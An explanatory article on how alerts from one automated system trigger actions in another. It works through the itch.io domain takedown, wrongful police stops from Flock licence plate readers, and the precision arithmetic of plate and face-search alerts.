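# When One Automated System's Alert Triggers Another System's Action: How Errors Spread and How to Stop Them

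## What an alert-to-action chain is

In an alert-to-action chain, one automated system (the upstream system) raises an alert and another system or organisation (the downstream system) acts on it. An alert is a message that something the upstream system watches for may be present. Banks, police forces, stock exchanges and internet companies all run such chains. For example, a fraud flag freezes a bank account, a roadside camera's match with a list of wanted licence plates leads to a traffic stop, or a fall in price sets off a sale by a trading program. These chains mostly work and go unnoticed by outsiders, so those with a detailed public record tend to be the ones that failed. One of the easier failures to follow took a website offline in December 2024.

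### The itch.io outage

Itch.io is a site where independent developers host and sell video games, more than 200,000 of them according to Slashdot's *Protecting 'Funko' Brand, AI-Powered 'BrandShield' Knocks Itch.io Offline After Questionable Registrar Communications*. One user put up a page about Funko Fusion, a game based on the toy company Funko's bobble-headed figures. BrandShield, a firm Funko uses to look for misuse of its brand online, found the page with a crawler, a program that reads web pages automatically. Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline* (2024) reprints a comment in which Itch.io's founder, Leaf Corcoran, described the page as a fan's work with screenshots and links to the official site.

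BrandShield sent reports to Linode, which runs itch.io's servers, and to iwantmyname, the registrar for the domain name "itch.io". Corcoran wrote that both reports alleged "fraud and phishing". (Phishing means tricking people into handing over passwords or card numbers, often through a copy of a site they trust.) He removed the page, disabled the uploader's account and told both companies. Linode confirmed and closed the case, but he heard nothing from iwantmyname.

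About five days later, on the night of 8 December in the United States, Corcoran found that his domain had the status "serverHold", which removes a name from the internet's address system. The servers kept running, and Techdirt's *IP Slapstick* noted that anyone who typed the site's numeric address into a browser could still reach it. For everyone else, the site was unreachable for about six hours, based on the times in Stevivor's *itch.io says Funko used “trash AI powered” report to take it offline*. Corcoran wrote to the registrar's abuse and support addresses, got no answer, and then complained on social media. His post drew over six million views within a day, according to Know Your Meme's *2024 itch.io Takedown*. The domain was back by 7 a.m. Eastern time.

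The companies' accounts only partly agree. Funko said that a partner had found a page "imitating the Funko Fusion development website" and that the takedown request concerned only this page. BrandShield also said it had asked for the removal of one address, and that the service providers had decided to take down the site. It told Gizmodo that its AI had identified the infringing content correctly (*Indie Game Platform Itch.io Says Its Domain Was Nuked*). Iwantmyname said it restored the domain after the registrant "finally responded to our notice" (PinkNews, *says it was shut down by Funko*, 2024). Slashdot reports that the registrar's owner later told Corcoran that his earlier reply had never arrived. Corcoran mostly blamed BrandShield, which he suspected of choosing the fraud label because it gets faster results than an ordinary copyright complaint.

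Itch.io inferred that the registrar's software cut off the domain by itself, though retellings often state this as fact. PC Gamer's *Indie games site Itch.io temporarily taken down by Funko* quotes the site's post, which said the registrar's automated system "likely" did it, and Corcoran wrote that he was "assuming" an unclosed ticket had run into an automatic deadline. The inference is reasonable and fits what the owner told him afterwards, but a clerk working through a list of unanswered notices would have caused the same outage.

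### The parts of a chain

The case has all the parts that any chain has, though two of them are out of public view.

| Part | What it is | In the itch.io case |
|---|---|---|
| Source record | What the system compares things with: a trademark, a photograph, a list of plates | Funko's names and images |
| Sensor | Whatever collects material from the world | BrandShield's web crawler |
| Classifier | The software that judges whether the material matches | BrandShield's AI |
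| Threshold | The degree of resemblance or suspicion at which a judgement becomes an alert | Unknown |
| Alert | The message that the thing may be present | The flag on the fan page, and then the report of "fraud and phishing" |
| Hand-off | The point where the alert passes to the next system or organisation | The reports' arrival at Linode and iwantmyname |
| Rule | What the receiver does with an alert of this type | Perhaps "no reply within some days, disable the domain" (Corcoran's inference) |
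| Action | What then happens to somebody | The hold on the entire domain |

Real chains usually have more hand-offs than are first reported. In a statement printed by Stevivor, BrandShield's chief executive, Yoav Keren, said that after the AI detects a possible threat, the firm's "Cybersecurity Threat hunters and IP lawyers" decide what to do. So the chain probably included a hand-off from BrandShield's software to its staff. The version of the statement that BrandShield posted on X leaves out the sentence about the threat hunters and lawyers.

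There may have been another at the far end. ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names worldwide, explains in *EPP Status Codes* that a registrar suspends a name with the code "clientHold", while "serverHold" comes from the registry, the organisation that keeps the master list for an ending such as .io. Corcoran saw "serverHold", but neither his account nor iwantmyname's explains how the registry became involved.

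The problem grew from one page to a whole site when the request went to the registrar. A registrar has no access to individual pages. ICANN's *Advisory* on abuse points out that registrars can act only on the whole registered name, so suspending it also takes down every subdomain. This weakens BrandShield's defence that it requested the removal of a single address. Short of suspending the name, iwantmyname could do little with such a request except pass it on to itch.io or to the host, and the host had already received one.

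The same advisory shows how a registrar can treat two phishing reports differently even when both are complete and correct. In one of ICANN's invented examples, the domain is five days old and contains only a fake bank login page, so the registrar suspends it within two business days. In the other, the phishing page is on one subdomain of a three-year-old site belonging to a car-dealership franchise. The registrar leaves that domain running because suspending it would harm everyone else who uses it, and asks the owner to remove the page by a set date. The responses differ because of what the registrar finds when it investigates. These obligations cover generic endings such as .com, not country-code endings such as .io, so they did not bind iwantmyname in this case, but they show that the problem was familiar before December 2024.

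### False alerts, missed cases, precision and base rate

BrandShield's alert was right that somebody was using Funko's property, which Gizmodo treats as undisputed. But the alert appears to have been wrong to call this phishing, because a fan page with links to the real site does not trick anyone out of a password. Funko's word "imitating" is the closest either company came to defending the label. Whether the alert was right hardly mattered by the night of the outage, since by Corcoran's account the page had been gone for five days.

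A *false alert* is an alert about something that is not there or is no longer true. An alert that was correct when one system raised it can become false before another system acts on it.

A *missed case* is the opposite error, in which the thing the system is meant to detect is present but no alert comes. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false alerts, and raising it does the reverse. Someone who connects two systems inherits the balance the upstream operator chose, often without knowing what it was.

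*Precision* is the share of alerts that are right. If a service sends a hundred phishing reports and ninety concern real phishing, its precision is 90 per cent. Precision doesn't measure missed cases, so a system that flags only the most blatant fakes can be right nearly every time and still miss most fakes. Other percentages can be mistaken for precision. BrandShield's website, as Slashdot quotes it, says the company can "detect and remove" threats such as brand impersonation "with over 98% success". If success means that the page came down, that figure would include takedowns based on mistaken alerts, such as that of the itch.io fan page.

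The *base rate* is the share of items a system examines that are what it is looking for. Very few of the many pages a crawler reads are phishing pages aimed at one toy company, so even a low rate of misjudging innocent pages produces many false alerts, which can outnumber the correct ones. Precision therefore depends on how a system is used. The same software can have high precision on pages that customers have already complained about and low precision on the open web.

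### Where the person stands

Chains also differ in what a human being does between the alert and the action. There are three arrangements.

Some chains have no person between the alert and the action. *Google Safe Browsing incident*, by Eric Selin, who runs a web-hosting company, describes one example. For about six hours on 25 September 2025, Google's list of dangerous sites included Selin's entire domain, statichost.eu, as deceptive. Anyone relying on the list who tried to visit a site on that domain saw a stern warning or was blocked outright. Selin does not think Google did anything particularly wrong by flagging malicious content, but says it cast "a pretty wide net". Automated trading also works this way, so one program's sale can trigger another's within moments. Some account and website shutdowns happen this way too, possibly including itch.io's.

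In other chains, a person receives the alert and passes it on without checking it. Most documented police cases are like this. An officer stops a car at gunpoint because a plate reader reported a match, or a detective bases an arrest on a face-recognition result, and nobody has first checked whether the match is correct. The file then shows a named person's decision, although the outcome is the same as if the software had triggered the action directly.

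In the third arrangement, a person checks the alert and can stop the action. That person needs both the authority to stop it and information beyond the alert to check the alert against. Only this arrangement gives the chain a checkpoint, a step between alert and action that can stop the action.

It is often hard to tell from outside whether a person reviews an alert before it leads to action. A thread on the domain traders' forum NamePros, *Registries blocking domains on Google's Safe Browsing blacklist*, quotes a notice in which the registry Radix told the owner of an .online domain that it had suspended the domain because Google had listed it. Radix doesn't say in the quoted notice whether anyone looked at the site first. It is also unclear whether BrandShield's staff reviewed this case. Keren describes them as a checkpoint, but if they did review it, they let through a report that called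 a fan page fraud. Knowing how often a reviewer has stopped an action would help more than knowing the reviewer's job title.

A single chain can also mix the arrangements, with a careful reviewer at one hand-off and nobody at the next, so each hand-off has to be assessed separately.

### Why a chain fails differently from a single system

When a faulty system works alone, its operator can usually see the damage and has a reason to repair the system. In a chain, the damage may occur where that operator can't see it. BrandShield's work ended when it sent the reports, and the outage affected itch.io, a customer of another company. If itch.io had been a smaller site with no audience to complain to, BrandShield might never have learned of the outage.

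The receiver, in turn, doesn't know how sure the sender was. Classifiers generally work in degrees of likelihood, but the report that reaches a registrar is an accusation in words, and "fraud and phishing" reads the same whether the software was nearly certain or barely over its threshold. Press coverage of the outage lost its uncertainty in a similar way. Itch.io had written "likely". The incident database of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an entry titled *AI Error Causes Itch.io Domain Takedown* (2024), whose text is AI-generated and labelled as such. One of its summaries states outright that the registrar's automated process disabled the domain "without human review", so a reader who starts from the database can't tell that this was a guess.

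Every part of a chain can work as designed while the whole fails. BrandShield's crawler was meant to find uses of Funko's brand, and it found one. Iwantmyname had sent a notice and, as far as it knew, had received no answer. The hold worked as intended. Linode received a report of the same alleged fraud from the same sender, but there the matter ended with Corcoran's reply. A better classifier at BrandShield would have prevented the outage, but so would a second email from iwantmyname, or checking the reported address on the day of the cut-off. Slashdot quotes Corcoran's complaint that no final warning came.

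### Why people automate the link

It can still be reasonable to let one system act on another's alert, partly because it saves time. A phishing site does its damage while it is up, so a review that takes three days may protect nobody. Openprovider's *Abuse investigation by registries* describes how the registry Radix tries to act before there is any damage, by suspending newly suspicious domains on signs such as trademarks in the name, the registration pattern and likeness to earlier registrations. In trading, a signal can stop being useful before a person has time to read it.

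Volume and cost are also reasons to automate. Gizmodo observes that companies like YouTube receive so many removal requests that they depend on automated systems to handle them. These companies often take material down without review, because prompt removal protects them from liability. Paying people to review every request would be expensive, and a wrong removal usually harms someone other than the company that saved the money.

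Slow or absent action also harms people. Interisle Consulting Group's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026) describes criminal gangs that registered hundreds of thousands of domain names for phishing, malware and scams. Two domain endings alone had nearly two million new registrations flagged for abuse. A blocklist entry is an alert from another system, but registrars and registries suspended only small percentages of the listed names.

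## Tracing a chain from source record to consequence

Before anyone can judge a connection between two systems, they need a drawing of the whole chain. Organisations tend to know their own part well and the rest vaguely, so making the drawing usually takes some phone calls. Start with the action and the person it falls on, and work back to the record that set it off. At each link, ask:

- Who runs it?
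- What does it receive?
- What does it drop from what it received?
- What does it assume about the links on either side?

It also helps to record one real value, such as a plate number, exactly as it appears at every link, because a diagram of the chain can look correct even when the value changes along the way.

Police license plate readers are a good case for practicing this kind of tracing because the chain is short, and body camera footage, lawsuits and police reports provide an unusually full record of where it goes wrong.

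### How an alert reaches a patrol car

A hot list is a list of licence plates that police want to be alerted to. Los Angeles police cars check plates against three of them, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026). California's justice department keeps one, and police forces all over the state add plates to it. The Los Angeles Police Department and the county sheriff's department each keep their own. The lists include stolen vehicles, vehicles linked to crimes, and vehicles connected with missing or at-risk people. The force that enters a plate on the state list has to remove it. The civilian unit that removes plates for the Los Angeles police works round the clock, but only on that department's entries.

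The National Crime Information Center (NCIC) is upstream of these lists. It is an FBI database to which police across the United States add records of stolen vehicles and plates. Flock Safety, the leading American supplier of roadside plate cameras, uses it for alerts, and police forces can add their own local lists.

A camera on a pole or a police car photographs a passing vehicle. Software reads the plate's characters from the image and compares them with the lists. If it finds a match, an alert appears on the officer's screen, and the officer decides whether to stop the car. The process takes moments, which is much of its appeal. In CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong*, the head of the largest police union calls the readers extremely important when someone has been abducted or an armed person is driving towards a target. The readers also save labour for short-staffed forces.

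### A wrong source record

On 28 June 2026, four police officers in Plymouth, Minnesota, boxed in a gold Range Rover outside a department store. The driver, Joel Feder, works for the car news site The Drive and had borrowed the car from its manufacturer, Jaguar Land Rover, to review it.

The trouble had started in Los Angeles, where somebody lost a plate from another of the manufacturer's cars during a photo shoot. These cars carry New Jersey plates with two full-size digits, two much smaller ones, then three letters. The Plymouth Police Department's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the lost plate as 34(03)DTM, with the small digits in brackets. Whoever entered it in the national database left out the small digits and typed 34DTM. Feder's plate, 34(10)DTM, is also 34DTM without the small digits.

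Accounts differ on which agency made the entry. The Plymouth officer understood that it was the Los Angeles Police Department and told the manufacturer to contact that department. In The Drive's *I Reported on Flock's Cameras. Now I'm One of the System's Mistakes*, Feder says it was the county sheriff's department. The difference matters because Feder learned that only the agency that made the entry could correct it.

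The entry dated from 24 June, and Plymouth officers received alerts on 26 and 28 June, according to their statement in FOX 9's *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*. After the first alert an officer looked for the car, but by then it was in Feder's garage. An officer told Feder that police were tracking four other cars with the same plate pattern around Minnesota that week.

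In July it happened again in Nebraska, to another motoring journalist in another borrowed Range Rover, this one with the plate 34(08)DTM. In *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop*, Tim Esterdahl (2026) describes an officer who soon suspected a mistake and tried to confirm it by checking the vehicle identification number, which is unique to each car. The police database had no record of the number, because the manufacturer had never sold the car and no state had registered it to an owner. The check should have ended the stop but prolonged it, because it relied on every lawful car being in the database. A replacement plate had reached the regional fleet office the day before the stop, but nobody had yet put it on the car.

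A chain should trace each record forward to everything it could affect, as well as back to its source. One typing mistake in California could have flagged any car in the fleet whose plate had the same first two digits and last three letters, in any town with a camera.

### Errors in reading and in matching

Reading turns a photograph into characters, and matching compares those characters with a list. People often call a failure at either step a misread, but reading errors and matching errors need different fixes.

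On 11 April 2024, a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, misread a 7 as a 2 on the plate of a red Dodge pickup, and police stopped the driver, Brandon Upchurch, as a suspected car thief. The police report, quoted by the local television station WTOL, described the plate as "misshapen and angled down". An officer set a police dog on Upchurch, who then spent several hours in jail. The stolen vehicle was a tan Chevrolet Malibu, according to Atlanta Black Star's *'What Is All You Doing, Man?'*. Comparing the vehicle types would have exposed the error even without a check of the plate. The charges against Upchurch were later dropped, and he agreed to a settlement with the city. The officer received a verbal reprimand for failing to verify the plate.

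On 11 February 2026, a camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread the final X on a car's license plate as a Y, which matched a stolen plate. According to the motoring site Carscoops, two officers ordered a couple out of their SUV at gunpoint and handcuffed them before a dispatcher radioed that the plate had no entry in the national database. The check worked, but it ran during the stop and finished too late to prevent it. A diagram that puts "verify plate" before "stop car" would hide this, so it's worth including any known times.

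Dirt, glare, plate frames and badly aimed cameras all cause misreads, and some pairs of characters are easy to confuse. In The Drive's *Flock's CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop*, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, says the system sends no alert if its confidence in any character is too low, but he wouldn't give the threshold. Such a filter still lets through a wrong character read with high confidence.

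The Plymouth alert had a different cause. Flock's chief communications officer, Joshua Thomas, told Feder that the software had looked for 34DTM, found those characters on the plate and ignored the rest. He said police want partial matches because a witness may remember only part of a number. Thomas also said, according to security writer Bruce Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, that the alert would have gone out even if the 10 had been full size. A sharper camera would therefore not have prevented it.

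The rule is sensible when police know they have only part of a number, but here nobody knew. The database had accepted an incomplete plate as complete. Jalopnik's *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working* points out that nothing seems to have distinguished a partial match from a full one. When Feder suggested that Flock mark the difference, Thomas called this fair feedback.

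A plate can also be matched to a record from the wrong state. In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, police held a mother and her family at gunpoint after matching their Colorado plate to a stolen motorcycle registered in Montana. The city paid $1.9 million to settle the case, according to CBS News. Different states can issue the same plate number, so a match needs the state as well as the characters. Los Angeles's inspector general lists the state among the details that plate readers get wrong.

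### A correct photograph of the wrong car

Even a fully accurate alert can lead to a wrongful arrest. When police have no plate number, they can use Flock's cameras to search for a car by features such as make, model and colour, which the company calls its "vehicle signature".

On 26 November 2025, San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking in the Golden Hill district. Officers had tried to stop the car but had not managed to read its plate. Times of San Diego reconstructed what followed from police reports. Twenty-three seconds after the attempted stop, a Flock camera five miles away in Old Town photographed a red Alfa Romeo. The car would have had to travel at nearly 800 miles an hour to be the same one. A detective received the picture and wrote that he recognised the car by its red paint and black tinted windows.

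Officers found the car in Old Town and arrested the three men who had been in it. Police brought the carjacking victim there, and the victim identified one of the men, Hugo Parra. Parra spent nearly a month in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges.

The error entered at the link between alert and action, where the detective used the car's appearance but left out the time and place. When a person runs a link, a check for lost information should include what that person doesn't look at. Parra and the car's owner are now suing the city. According to 10News, they argue that searching Flock's records for the car's plate would have shown that it drove straight from an apartment complex to the cigar lounge where police arrested them. The city isn't commenting on the case, and no court has ruled on the claim.

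### What the hand-off loses

An alert doesn't immediately show Los Angeles officers why a plate is on a hot list, so the same sort of alert may mean a stolen car, an armed suspect or a missing person. Officers have to look up the reason on their patrol car's computer.

Yet officers often respond with extreme caution or with what the department calls a high-risk stop. They call for backup, a helicopter and a supervisor, draw their weapons, take cover behind their own car and order everyone out. Department policy requires officers to try to verify an alert before a stop, and the inspector general notes that they use what they find to decide whether a high-risk stop is necessary. But officers learn why the vehicle is listed, the most important fact for choosing a response, only if they look it up. The police and sheriff's lists even contain instructions for officers who come across a listed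 vehicle. None of the inspector general's three recommendations would add the reason for the listing to the alert.

Something similar happened in Plymouth. The officer who led the stop wrote that when he looked up 34DTM, he found a lost manufacturer's plate. At the scene, another officer told Feder it was registered as stolen. Feder's explanation is that police file lost plates as stolen because anyone who finds one could put it on a car. That may be a reasonable way to file them, but the word "stolen" determined the response. The police chief, Eric Fadden, told Feder that officers had boxed him in because they were dealing with a suspected felony, and that such drivers are statistically likely to be armed and to flee. (The officers kept their guns holstered.)

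People can also fail to pass on a correction. According to Upchurch's lawsuit, the Toledo officer read the pickup's actual plate number to a dispatcher during the stop but carried on because Upchurch's behaviour made him suspicious. When other officers arrived, he allegedly told them that the driver was not complying but did not mention that the plates didn't match. They pointed their guns at the truck.

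### Counting the wrongful stops

The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) is the broadest attempt so far to collect such cases. The institute, a public-interest law firm, searched press reports and court records and by July 2026 had found 27 cases since 2018, most of them since 2023. Machine errors accounted for about a third. In the rest, officers had entered wrong information or misinterpreted what the system showed them. In nearly two-thirds of the cases, officers drew their guns before they realised the mistake. The online list has since grown to 36 entries, one of which is a set of figures from Roseville, California, rather than a stop.

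It isn't possible to calculate a rate from these numbers, because nobody knows how many stops across the country begin with an alert. The institute thinks 27 is an undercount. Its count leaves out cameras mounted on police cars, which are the main kind in Los Angeles, and a short stop that ends with an apology rarely gets into a newspaper or a court file. Because such stops are rarely recorded, the share of cases with drawn guns is probably higher here than among wrongful stops in general. The institute also isn't neutral, as it represents residents who are suing two cities over their plate cameras.

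Machine and human errors are harder to separate than they look. The institute's list describes the Minnesota and Nebraska stops as misreads, but Flock and the Plymouth police both attribute the Minnesota stop to the incomplete entry. CBS News investigated and verified more than a dozen wrongful stops, and found that they often came from a mix of machine and human mistakes. But if the institute's division is even roughly right, a camera that never misread a character would have prevented only a minority of these cases.

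### "Verify the alert"

Flock says an alert is only a lead. It told FOX 9 that it consistently advises police to check the plate, the vehicle and the circumstances independently before they act. This is a fair reply for Toledo and Sherwood, where a careful look at the plate would have been enough, but it is less convincing as a description of how police behave. The Denver Focal's *Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint* (2026) reports a stop in Colorado that went ahead although dispatchers had twice cleared the plate.

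In Plymouth, the officer checked the alert by running 34DTM through the national database, which was bound to return the same entry that had triggered the alert. The department told FOX 9 that an officer checking the plate by hand would have received the same information, which is true if the officer typed 34DTM. Typing 3410DTM would have tested whether the entry was about this car, but nobody did, although the alert came with a close-up in which the 10 was legible. Fadden said his officers had missed the small digits and that he would have missed them on a moving car.

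An instruction to verify therefore has to specify which two things the officer compares. For plates, that means reading the number off the car or the photograph and looking it up, rather than copying the number from the alert.

### A worksheet for one stop

The table traces the Plymouth stop in chronological order. The hardest column to fill in on a blank copy is usually the one for what a link drops, because the people who run a link often don't know what it discards. An "unknown" in that column is worth keeping, along with the name of someone who could resolve it.

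| Link | Who runs it | What it receives | What it drops | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List entry | Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, according to The Drive | A report of a lost plate, 34(03)DTM | The small digits, 03 | The number as typed is the whole plate |
| National database | FBI | 34DTM | Nothing further, but it gives no sign that the number is incomplete | The agency that made the entry got it right and will correct it if not |
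| Camera and reading | Flock | The rear of a car with the plate 34(10)DTM | Unknown: the software may or may not have read the small digits | The picture is clear enough to read |
| Match | Flock, using a rule it says police want | 34DTM from the list, and the plate as read | The extra 10, and the fact that the match is partial | Extra characters don't matter |
| Alert | Flock, to Plymouth police | A match and two photographs | The difference between a lost plate and a stolen one | An officer will compare the photograph with the listed number |
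| Check | A Plymouth officer | The alert for 34DTM | The number on the car itself, which nobody looked up | A database entry for 34DTM confirms the alert |
| Stop | Four Plymouth officers | A plate that two lookups seem to agree is stolen | The possibility that the plate is merely lost, or belongs to another car | The driver may be armed and may flee |

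## What a single alert is worth

Whoever connects the two systems needs to know the alert's precision, meaning the share of alerts that are right, in the place where the system will run. A drawing of the chain shows where an alert can go wrong, but not how often it does. Suppliers' figures can mislead. Flock, for instance, advertises the share of plates its cameras read correctly, which is easily mistaken for precision.

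### Precision for plates

Three numbers determine the precision of a plate alert:

- q, the share of passing plates that are on the hot list (the base rate)
- r, the chance that the system reads a listed plate correctly
- m, the chance that the system mistakes an unlisted plate for a listed one

For any one passing car, the chance that it is listed and sets off a correct alert is q·r. The chance that it is unlisted and sets off a false alert is (1 − q)·m. Precision is the first of these divided by the total:

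precision = q·r / (q·r + (1 − q)·m)

Suppose, for illustration, that one passing plate in 10,000 is listed, that the cameras read 93% of listed plates correctly, and that they mistake one unlisted plate in 20,000 for a listed one. Out of a million passing plates, 100 are listed, and 93 of those set off a correct alert. The other 999,900 produce about 50 false alerts. So 93 of about 143 alerts are correct, a precision of about 65%. About a third of the alerts are wrong, even though the system flags only one unlisted plate in 20,000.

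Precision depends more on m and the share of plates that are listed than on how reliably the cameras read listed plates. If the cameras read every listed plate perfectly, precision would rise only to 67%, because the 50 false alerts would remain. Halving m instead would raise it to 79%. On a road where only one plate in 100,000 is listed, the same cameras would produce about nine correct alerts for every 50 false ones, and precision would fall to 16%. A precision figure measured in one town therefore can't be assumed to hold in another.

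### Why 93% accuracy doesn't mean that 7% of alerts are wrong

Flock claims that its cameras accurately capture 93 out of every 100 plates, according to the Institute for Justice. The company also advertises more than 20 billion readings a month, from which the institute infers well over a billion wrong readings. The arithmetic is right, but almost none of those errors trigger an alert, because the wrong characters aren't on any hot list. In the example above, the false alert rate is one in 20,000. If the cameras misread 7% of unlisted plates, only about one misreading in 1,400 matches a listed number.

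The share of wrong alerts can therefore be far above or below 7%. With the same cameras on a road where one car in a hundred was listed, fewer than 1% of alerts would be wrong. When a camera misreads a listed plate, the system usually misses the car.

Flock has also quoted an accuracy of more than 96%, but Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* reports that this figure is for single characters in optimal conditions. If a plate had seven characters, each with an independent 96% chance of being read correctly, the whole plate would be right only 75% of the time. The true share of correct plates would be higher because real errors cluster on dirty or badly lit plates. Still, a buyer comparing two suppliers should check whether each one measures accuracy by character or by plate.

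A better camera lowers m, but m also depends on the matching rule. Flock's partial matching, which contributed to the false alert in Plymouth, flags more wanted cars but also more innocent ones. A longer hot list raises m too, because a misread plate has more numbers it could match. And m is only an average. A driver whose plate differs from a listed one by a single easily confused character may set off a false alert nearly every time they pass.

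### Roseville's count

Few police forces publish the precision of their alerts, but the police department in Roseville, California, does. It reported in a public statement that 1,011 of 1,427 alerts about stolen vehicles or vehicles linked to felonies (71%) were misreads. The other 416 were correct matches, so precision was 29%.

The alerts date from 2023 and 2024. Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* (2026) describes the records behind them, which Business Insider obtained. The cameras confused similar characters, took blurred pictures and sometimes missed vehicles altogether. They repeatedly misread a 9 as an 8 on one innocent driver's plate, which made it match a stolen car's. Flock doesn't dispute the problems but says the installation was unusual because the city was using older hardware and had asked for cameras mounted higher and farther from traffic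 than the company normally recommends.

That may well be right, but the formula allows another explanation. If the cameras read 93% of listed plates correctly, a precision of 29% means that m was about 2.3 times q. With one passing plate in 10,000 on the list, the cameras would have to mistake about one unlisted plate in 4,400 for a listed one. But if they made that mistake only once in 20,000 plates, as in the earlier example, precision would still be 29% with about one passing plate in 45,000 on the list. Telling which explanation is right would require the number of plates scanned, which the department's statement doesn't include.

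The 29% may also be slightly too high, because it counts every alert where the plate on the car matched the plate on the list. Such an alert is still false if the agency that listed the plate no longer wants the vehicle. Roseville's dispatchers check this with the agency, but the department doesn't say how often the vehicle is no longer wanted.

Even so, the department says that no misread has led to a stop or an arrest, because staff compare the photograph with the listed number before officers look for the car. It still uses the system and credits it with helping to find suspects in attempted murders, armed robberies and burglaries. A precision of 29% is tolerable when staff check the photograph first, but much less so if officers stop a car at gunpoint on the alert alone.

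The Institute for Justice found that in a typical reporting period in Oak Park, Illinois, police released the driver because of data problems in a third or more of the traffic stops that began with a Flock alert. This figure isn't comparable with Roseville's 71%, because Oak Park counted at a later stage, after the alerts had passed whatever checks the officers made.

### How face search works

A plate reader looks for an exact string of characters, or part of one. Faces have no such string, so face search measures similarity. The software finds the face in a picture, straightens it and passes it through a neural network, which converts it into a list of numbers called a template. Pictures of the same person should produce similar templates. The software then scores how similar the search photo's template is to each one in the database and sorts the results by score.

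The operator can set a threshold, a score below which the system returns nobody, with the usual trade-off between false alerts and missed cases.

A similarity score is not a probability, and developers choose their own scales. Some scales run from 0 to 1, some from 0 to 100, and one from 300 to 10,000, according to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known public tests of face recognition. *Face Recognition* (2026), by Patrick Grother of NIST, gives the scores that four algorithms assigned to a pair of photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One algorithm scored the pair at 6,804. Another, from 2025, scored it at 0.41, which was a strong match because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people score that high on that algorithm. A 2014 algorithm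 gave a higher score, 0.56, but this was a failed match because about one in 500 pairs of different people score that high on it.

Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* describes the wrongful arrest of Robert Dillon in Florida, which followed a facial recognition match with a "93 percent similarity score." That score did not mean there was a 93% chance that he was the man in the picture.

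A score gets its meaning from the false match rate, the chance that two different people would score at least as high. The chance that a particular match is wrong depends not only on this rate but also on how many faces the system searched and whether the right person was among them.

### Why a list without a threshold always has a top candidate

Police have traditionally run face searches without a threshold. The system returns a fixed number of candidates, say the eight most similar faces, whatever their scores. If the person in the photo is in the database, the right face will usually be at or near the top. If not, the system still returns a ranked list of eight faces, all of them wrong. In NIST's terms, the false positive rate for searches of people who aren't in the database is therefore 100%.

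That is acceptable if the person receiving the list expects most or all of the candidates to be wrong. NIST considers this mode suitable for investigations in which people review the candidates, and recommends a threshold for automated uses such as boarding an aircraft. Problems arise when someone connects a system built for investigations to one designed for automated use, which then treats the top candidate as a "match".

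### Precision for faces

With a threshold, the calculation resembles the one for plates. Let N be the number of faces in the database and f the false match rate at the chosen threshold. Let g be the chance that the culprit is in the database at all, and h the hit rate, the chance that the system returns the culprit if so. On average, each search then yields g·h right candidates and about N·f wrong ones:

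share of candidates who are right ≈ g·h / (g·h + N·f)

The table assumes that the culprit is in the database half the time and that the system finds 90% of those who are.

| Faces in database | False match rate | Wrong candidates per search | Share of candidates who are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 | 4% |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 31% |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 82% |
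| 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 82% |

Apple claims a false match rate of roughly one in a million for unlocking a phone with a face, which works well because the phone makes only one comparison. A search of ten million faces makes ten million comparisons, so at the same rate it would return about ten false matches.

The chance that the culprit is in the database, g, is usually the hardest input to estimate. In the third row of the table, lowering g from 50% to 5% cuts the share of correct candidates from 82% to 31%.

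The value of an alert also changes during an investigation. Grother describes a procedure, which he associates with the face-search company Clearview AI, in which an operator whose strict search returns nothing may repeat it with a lower threshold. The empty result is evidence that the person isn't in the database. If the search has a 90% hit rate, an empty result reduces the chance that the culprit is in the database from 50% to about 9%. The second search has a higher false match rate and a much smaller chance of finding the right person, so its candidates deserve far less trust than those from a first search.

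Live surveillance has an even lower base rate, because nearly everyone who walks past the camera is not on the list. In Grother's example, a casino checks 10,000 visitors a day against a list of 500 known cheats, with a false match rate of one in a million, so it can expect five false alerts a day. If one real cheat comes in each day and the system always recognises them, five out of six alerts are false.

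The formula assumes that comparisons are independent and that the false match rate is the same for everyone. Some algorithms don't compare the photo with every face, and others adjust their scores to the database, so their false positives stay roughly level as the database grows. A buyer should ask how often a search for someone who isn't in the database returns a candidate, measured on a database as large as the one the buyer will use. When this figure, the false positive identification rate, is small, it can replace N·f in the formula.

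### How accurate the best algorithms are

Modern face search is very accurate on good photographs. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from NEC missed only 0.15% of the people who were in the database, at a setting where one in a thousand searches for someone who wasn't there still returned a candidate. If the culprit were in the database half the time, the formula would give 99.8% of candidates as correct. If the culprit were there only one time in a hundred, about 91% would still be right.

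Face search has improved since then. In NIST's latest one-to-many tests, from August 2026, the French company Idemia ranked first in every type of mugshot search, including one against 12 million identities. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) also says that it cut errors in matching visa and border photographs by more than 40% compared with its 2025 entry. In June, Grother told an audience that face search will succeed "100% of the time" given a leading recent algorithm, a reasonably recent picture of the person in the database, and a search photo without serious defects or manipulation. To demonstrate, he had put his own 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people, and ten algorithms found it from pictures of him in shadow, looking sharply up or down, or in full profile.

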